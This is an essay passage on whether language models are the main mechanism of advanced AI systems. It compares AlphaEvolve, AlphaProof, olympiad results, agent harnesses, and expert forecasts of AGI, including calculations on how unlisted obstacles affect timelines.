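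*CodeEvolve* (2025) ran a similar loop with a 30-billion-parameter open model and with Google's Gemini 2.5. On one problem, packing 26 circles into a square, the two models were practically equal (2.63598 and 2.63597, where higher is better), and both slightly beat AlphaEvolve. On another, packing 11 hexagons into a larger one, Gemini did better (3.938 against 4.028, where lower is better). The benefit of a better model therefore depends on the problem. The loop also saved evaluations, since a naive baseline needed more than twice as many to match the full method on the 26 circles.

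The language model supplies much of the knowledge, but not always enough. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested a related system on predicting the properties of molecules. Evolutionary search using only the model's built-in knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system could also look up research, the score reached 0.815.

An evaluation function judges the candidate solutions, and people have to write that function. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. This work is easy to overlook because it happens before the successful run.

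Older evolutionary programs changed code using hand-written rules, which were hard to design and could miss what mattered in a field. AlphaEvolve replaced those rules with a language model. Random edits usually break a program, and the model's proposals are far better than random ones. It is fair to call the model the main source of ideas in AlphaEvolve, but the system needs the evaluator to separate good ideas from bad ones.

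### A model trained against a proof checker

AlphaProof takes a mathematical statement in the formal language Lean. Its network reads the current state of the proof, suggests several next steps and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the promising suggestions, Lean carries out each step and returns the new state, and the search continues from there. The output is a proof that Lean has checked in full.

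*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network was trained. The network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate steps from human proofs. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones, and the network trained on these by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. The network is therefore a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, although it cannot hold a conversation.

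When Hubert and colleagues increased the computation for search from two minutes to twelve hours per problem on one chip, AlphaProof's success rate on past olympiad problems rose from 33% to 44%. But training reduced the need for search, because the network learned to suggest directly what the search program previously had to find. The final network solved about 30% of the problems with only 300 simulated steps of search, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

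A part can be essential during training and matter less afterwards. Without Lean, AlphaProof would have had no reliable reward to learn from. Once trained, the network could still suggest sensible steps without Lean, but nobody could be sure the resulting proof was correct.

### A planner with language as its interface

LeCun's preferred design gives the language model the smallest role. The system takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs a movement. The language model turns the instruction into a goal, a world model such as a JEPA predicts the results of different movements, and a search program picks the sequence of movements whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

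If the language model were removed, a person could still show the robot a picture of the goal, as V-JEPA 2's developers did, but the planner could not compare movements without the world model. The language model would then be a component by any of the tests.

| Design | Knowledge | Proposals | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | Language model and formal descriptions | Language model | Critics |
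| AlphaEvolve | Language model, user's background material | Language model | User's evaluation function |
| AlphaProof | Network and Lean's library | Network and search | Lean |
| World-model planner | World model | Search | Predicted distance from the goal |

The planner shows that an AI system doesn't have to be organised around a language model. But existing planners of this kind control movement or do other narrow tasks, while the strongest general systems are organised around language models.

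### From silver to gold at the mathematical olympiad

Google DeepMind used very different systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025, and comparing them shows how the division of work between the language model and other components changed. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the earlier system, and *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the later one.

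| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof, and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry | Gemini Deep Think |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |
| Form of the problems | Experts translated them into formal language | Ordinary language |
| Time | Up to three days per problem | Within the contest's 4.5-hour limit |
| Search | Over formal steps, with extra training on each hard problem | Several lines of reasoning in parallel |
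| Checking during the work | Formal software | No formal checker |

The improvement was slightly smaller than the medals suggest, because the 2024 system missed gold by one point. The change in method matters more. In 2024, a general language model had only a supporting role. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A year later, Gemini did everything from reading the problem to writing the proof, without the translation step or the geometry program, and it had to notice its own mistakes.

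Some help still came from outside the model. Luong and Lockhart say the team gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. The parallel reasoning may also have needed separate software to combine the attempts. The olympiad's officials confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system.

The comparison is uncontrolled, because the problems were different and Gemini is almost certainly much larger than AlphaProof's network. But it is hard to maintain that gold-level mathematics requires a formal checker, especially as OpenAI's model also scored 35 that year. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company RedNote announced the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше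 набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored perfectly. An investor then gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and all four scored a perfect 42.

Formal systems also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two agents that write Lean proofs solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates. Proof checkers also become more valuable as proofs get longer, because mathematicians can mark an olympiad answer by hand but need a computer to check a proof that runs to millions of lines.

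### Do tools vindicate hybrid systems?

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. A program for adding numbers applies the same rule to numbers of any size, while a network may become unreliable on numbers much longer than those in its training data. Marcus therefore feels vindicated now that companies let their models write and run code. He reasons that a code interpreter would not improve the networks' results so much if networks were enough by themselves.

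The usual reply is that the model learned when to use the tool. An interpreter can't solve a word problem alone. The model has to recognise that a program would help, write it and make sense of its output. Developers can train this skill like any other. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* notes that the developers of Seed-Prover 1.5 trained the model itself to use tools, and it then solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems.

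Marcus is right that a model with an interpreter is a hybrid system, and that the interpreter adds exactness that the model lacks. Google DeepMind called AlphaGeometry 2 a "neuro-symbolic hybrid system". But interpreters existed for decades without solving olympiad problems, so they can't explain most of the recent progress. The 2025 olympiad gold medals are also evidence against the stronger claim that a network needs an explicit symbolic part to do difficult mathematics.

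Marcus's critics tend to overlook training, though. Much of the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code depends on programs that check the answers. A model may later work without those programs, but part of its ability still comes from training with them. Marcus could fairly call this a hybrid training method, even if the result is a single network.

### Hassabis's middle position

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, falls between LeCun and those who think larger models will be enough. In January 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that he was sure large foundation models would be "the key component of the final AGI systems". The only question he left open was whether they are "a key component or the only component". He leaned towards thinking one or two big breakthroughs were still needed, and mentioned continual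 learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning.

"Foundation model" is a broader term than "language model". Google trains Gemini on images and video as well as text, and Hassabis hopes eventually to combine all its abilities, including video generation, in one model. He sees a good video generator as a step towards a world model, which he thinks is essential for planning in the real world. In June he doubted that models could reach AGI by improving themselves on text and code alone, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). He agrees with LeCun that AI needs a model of the physical world, but expects it to develop from systems like Gemini.

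He also defines AGI demandingly, as having all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, as well as physical skill. Someone who only requires the breadth of an ordinary adult might agree with him about what current models lack but think they need fewer breakthroughs. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years, down from five to ten in January. His list of missing abilities therefore doesn't imply a long delay.

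### Agents in late 2026

The ARC games give the best recent comparison, because ARC Prize ran an older and a newer model in the same harness and also ran the newer one in two harnesses. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness raised the score by about 55 points. Moving Astra to a better harness raised its score by about 37 points, the gain Constantin (2026) emphasises in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The better harness could not make up for the weaker model, since Sol stayed below 40% with much the same settings.

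The better harness also didn't supply knowledge of the games, suggest moves or judge them. It only kept the model's own reasoning available. Constantin adds that on the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the better one, probably because it had less to work out again. The language model was therefore the main mechanism here, but it depended on a memory it did not have by itself.

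Coding agents look similar, in that the model proposes changes, the harness runs them, and much of the judgement about whether they work comes from the program's tests. On the benchmark that Liu and Han cite, changing the model affected results more than changing the harness. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are further evidence that the model is important, since most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

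Language models do less well on open-ended work. When Epoch AI tried to automate its own tasks, the models supplied the proposals and much of the knowledge, but staff had to catch an unreadable chart and a finding that came from a bad setting. No program could do that checking for them. The language model was still the main mechanism of those agents, but it was not good enough to do the work alone.

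### What the dispute is about

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. By LeCun's definition, a system that selects among many candidates is not a pure LLM, but others would call it an LLM given more computing time. The two sides could agree on how Deep Think won its gold medal and still disagree about whether a language model won it. "Main" is also ambiguous. In AlphaProof, the network produces the proof and the proof checker guarantees that it is correct, so which one is the main component depends on which job matters more to the reader.

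Whether outside parts become less important as models improve is an empirical question. The olympiad results suggest that they do on any fixed set of problems. Checkers may still look indispensable in frontier research because, as the table of success rates suggests, they help most with problems that models solve some of the time, and researchers mostly study those problems. To measure the trend, a developer could run several generations of models on the same problems, with and without each outside part, and see whether the difference in success rates narrows. The developer would also have to add harder problems, because an outside part can't raise the score of a model that already solves every problem alone.

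It is also unclear whether another kind of proposer could replace the language model. A JEPA-based planner that matched AlphaEvolve's results with the same evaluator would be strong evidence that language models are not the only option, but nobody seems to have built one that comes close.

The hardest thing to predict is how AI systems will gain the abilities they still lack. In olympiad mathematics, separate programs at first did most of the search and error-checking, and training later enabled the model to do much of that work itself. Continual learning could develop the same way, first through notes kept by the software around the model and later through better training of the same network. It could instead require a separate memory system or a different kind of network, in which case Hassabis would be right that foundation models are a key component but not the only one.

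## Obstacles nobody has identified, and forecasts

Hassabis's list of missing abilities, like every other critic's list of limits, includes only what somebody has already noticed. Researchers have often discovered an obstacle to AI only after removing an easier one, so more obstacles probably remain than have been identified. It is hard to know how much a forecast should allow for obstacles nobody has found.

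### Where new obstacles come from

In the 1950s and 1960s, programs proved theorems in logic and played draughts well. Recognising a cup or crossing a cluttered room was much harder, although few people had thought of these as signs of intelligence. Something similar happened with language models. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, had expected a machine that could converse this fluently to have much more "actual understanding" than these models do.

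Demski wrote this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with another safety researcher, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search and which a computer doesn't contain by default. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He also thinks that when an AI achieves an impressive result, it shows that the task needed less general intelligence than people had assumed. He concludes that someone who doesn't know how many ideas are missing should spread their estimate of when AGI will arrive over a long period. He gave the AI companies' current work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030, and put Demski's figure at 60%.

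Mateusz, a listener at the live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, compared it to whack-a-mole, because Benson-Tilsen could keep naming shortcomings of language models and Demski could keep suggesting ways around them. Mateusz said that at some point Demski should generalise and expect shortcomings that nobody has identified yet. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon would then need a theory of intelligence that covers all of these shortcomings in advance.

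Thane Ruthenis gave an example in *A Bear Case* (2025), a list of sceptical predictions. He wrote that language models produce plenty of ideas but can't pick out the good ones without a person's help. He said this problem had looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5, or perhaps GPT-2, but nobody had fixed it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, compares language models to chess engines, which get better every year but will never take over the world. He thinks language models may also keep improving at some things but always stay bad at others that matter more. Byrnes says he has never published his full case for this and doesn't plan to, so others can't easily assess it.

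### Retries and new paradigms

Demski replied to Mateusz that AI developers can fail as many times as they like. A single unnoticed problem with a superintelligent system might be fatal, but when a model fails at a task, its developers just learn what to work on next. He also said that language models don't have to overcome every obstacle themselves if they become good enough at AI research to speed up the search for whatever is missing.

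The first reply seems right, and if it is, most hidden obstacles would only cause delays. The second is more doubtful. Benson-Tilsen answered that the missing ideas are of a kind most researchers never have, and that working faster on the wrong problem doesn't help. Epoch AI's later experiment gives him some support, since neither model came close to reinventing a recent human training method. But his premise that models do badly on truly novel tasks has become much harder to defend in mathematics.

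The blogger Scott Alexander grants the sceptics their main claim in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) and asks how long a new paradigm would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $a$ years can expect to last about $a$ more. The idea behind it is that we are probably not at a special moment in its history. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last big idea and the next, the chance that the next one arrives within $t$ years is

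$$P(T\le t)=\frac{t}{a+t}$$

Alexander applied the rule to language models and to deep learning. The other two rows use landmarks from his own list.

| An idea as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer and language models | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
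| Neural networks | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years |

He therefore argues that someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three years. He adds that companies could scale up a new method quickly because they already have the computers.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from "language models are not enough" that "there is plenty of time". Byrnes doesn't conclude that, and loosely guesses 5 to 25 years. As a forecast, though, the table depends almost entirely on how big the missing idea is, which Lindy's law can't determine. The next big idea may also be the wrong one, or the first of several needed, as people who expect hidden obstacles would predict.

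### What one unlisted obstacle does to a forecast

Suppose that AGI requires developers to overcome three known obstacles, such as learning after training, judgement in open-ended work and physical skill. Suppose also that each has an 80% chance of falling by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all three fall is

$$0.8^3\approx 51\%$$

A fourth obstacle that nobody has listed, with a 70% chance of falling in time, lowers this to

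$$0.8^3\times 0.7\approx 36\%$$

The multiplication is valid only if the obstacles are independent, and they may not be. A better way to learn from few examples might help with all of them at once. For instance, suppose there is a 50% chance of a single advance that removes every obstacle. To keep the separate chances at 80% and 70%, each known obstacle must then fall 60% of the time without that advance, and the unlisted one 40% of the time. All three known obstacles now fall with a probability of

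$$0.5+0.5\times0.6^3\approx 61\%$$

and all four with a probability of 54%. The unlisted obstacle takes away only 7 points instead of 15.

There may be unlisted shortcuts too. The most discussed candidate is AI that speeds up its own development, which Alexander calls one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast in *My AI Opinions* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study of whether progress in the next few years could squeeze six years' worth of advances into two. The median answer was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Faster research would not necessarily remove every obstacle, but 20% will do as an illustration of the chance that some shortcut makes the whole list irrelevant:

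| How the obstacles fall | Three known | One unlisted added | Shortcut added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 51% | 36% | 49% |
| Half the time through one advance | 61% | 54% | 63% |
| Always together, as far as possible | 80% | 70% | 76% |

If the obstacles are independent, a shortcut with a 24% chance would exactly offset the unlisted obstacle. At the superforecasters' 8%, the shortcut would raise the forecast only from 36% to 41%. Unknowns are therefore a better reason for a wide forecast than for a late one. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini likewise argues for "wide margins of error" about AI's future.

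### How large a discount is too large

The calculation sets no limit on the number of unlisted obstacles. If each has a 70% chance of being overcome, adding two lowers the independent forecast to 25%, adding five lowers it to 9%, and adding ten lowers it to about 1%. Someone could have made the same argument in 2024 about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, or about almost any ambitious project. If ambitious projects succeed more than 1% of the time, a discount that lowers the forecast to 1% is too large.

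A better way to set the discount would be to collect past AI goals whose obstacles researchers had listed in advance, and count how often they reached the goal on time once those obstacles were gone. If they did so in seven cases out of ten, 70% would be a fair estimate of the chance that no unlisted obstacle causes a delay. Nobody seems to have made such a count, and recent examples are mixed. Models succeeded at olympiad mathematics soon after they learned to reason at length. At Epoch AI, however, models that were good at coding and data analysis still failed at the organisation's own tasks, often through poor judgement.

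The discount should also be smaller for later dates, because people can work on an obstacle once they have found it. If they have a 50% chance of removing it in any three-year period, the chance that it remains is 50% after three years and about 10% after ten. A hidden obstacle is therefore a much better reason to doubt a forecast for 2028 than one for 2050.

It is less clear what could count against the argument itself. One reader of *A Bear Case* complained that the observations that would change Ruthenis's mind amounted to language models already being AGI. Another thought this might be unavoidable, because nobody understands intelligence well enough to say which steps come before it. Byrnes's position has a similar difficulty. One of his examples of what existing AI can't do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and by the time a system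 could do this, the question would be largely settled.

Smaller tests can still show whether hidden obstacles are common. If they are, models that pass the tests for every known ability should still disappoint in practice, for reasons nobody had listed. Patel thinks this was already happening in December 2025. He said firms got little value from AI outside coding because the models lacked necessary abilities, and that blaming slow adoption by businesses was an excuse. If models passed such tests and then did the work, the case for further hidden obstacles would be much weaker.

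Ruthenis also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, which he did not expect, this might invalidate the rest of his predictions. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come much closer than he expected, so by his own standard he should be less confident in those predictions.

### Predictions with a date, a model or a test

Either side would look foolish if judged by its worst predictions, so the table below lists one prediction from each of several prominent people, chosen by the same criteria. Each prediction had to name a year, a model or a test by which others could judge it. Where someone had made several, the table gives the one closest to the question of general intelligence.

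This rule excludes some famous statements. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), but he gave no date. LeCun also gave no date when he said "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, 2026). Elon Musk's prediction in the table also comes from Fortune, and Amodei's comes from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

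| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Wrong |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text won't know that pushing a table moves the object on it | Wrong: chatbots answered such questions by 2023 |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Wrong by most definitions |
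| Chollet, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-2 will still be hard for o3, which may score under 30% | Right: the released o3 scored about 3% |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| Amodei, January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Open until the end of 2027 |

Marcus's prediction deserves less credit than Chollet's, because someone who says "not this year" every year will be wrong only once. Chollet named a particular model and a low score, and could easily have been wrong. But he did not identify a lasting limit, since later models scored above 95% on the same test. Six predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate. Among the failures, LeCun was wrong about something that language models would never learn, while Simon and Musk were wrong about when machines would be able to do everything. These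 errors are roughly what one would expect if named obstacles tend to be overcome and others then appear.

A whole list of predictions that one person made at the same time gives a better sample. Ruthenis published his in March 2025, with these results:

- He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2025. This was too optimistic. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the benchmark's makers had only then declared its hardest tier saturated.
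- He expected reinforcement learning not to generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check. This has held up partly, because a large gap remains, but models have also improved at freelance projects that only people can judge.
- He expected reports of AI producing innovations by itself to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. This was wrong in mathematics, where a single prompt was enough for most of OpenAI's results.
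- He expected GPT-5 and its successors to bring "meaningless benchmark jumps". Nobody can score this one without first agreeing on which improvements are meaningful.

The last item helps explain why track records have not settled the argument. Epoch AI looked at how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, mostly on benchmarks. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

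### What experts expect

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This is decent evidence that many researchers doubted scaling at the time. But the wording covers all current approaches, not only language models, and is about scaling them up rather than improving them. Someone who expects a language model with a better memory to reach AGI could also have chosen "unlikely".

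The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning, 36% those on the topic of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to answer.

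The survey is also old. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Another of its results now looks doubtful. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, but a few months later Gemini won olympiad gold without a formal checker.

In 2023 a larger survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues asked thousands of researchers when AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives their median as a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier put the 50% date at 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review adds that asking about the "full automation of labor" instead moved the median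 by more than 69 years. The two questions are very similar, so the answers can't be precise estimates. The review also warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be overrepresented.

Experts disagree widely even about a single, well-defined achievement. In a 2025 survey that the review describes, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. Whether this counts as AI solving it depends on how the credit is divided.

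The most useful forecasts from 2026 concern the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an agent would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, to rise from 1.5 hours in April to only 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. If it has instead been doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported for METR's 50% horizon in November, it will be about 7.5 hours by the end of December.

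By that estimate, all three groups were too cautious, including the experts. This is some evidence against lowering forecasts a lot to allow for unknown obstacles, at least over a few months. But these are software tasks that a program can grade, where developers quickly find out what is holding a model back. A hidden obstacle could last much longer in work where nobody can easily tell that the model has failed.
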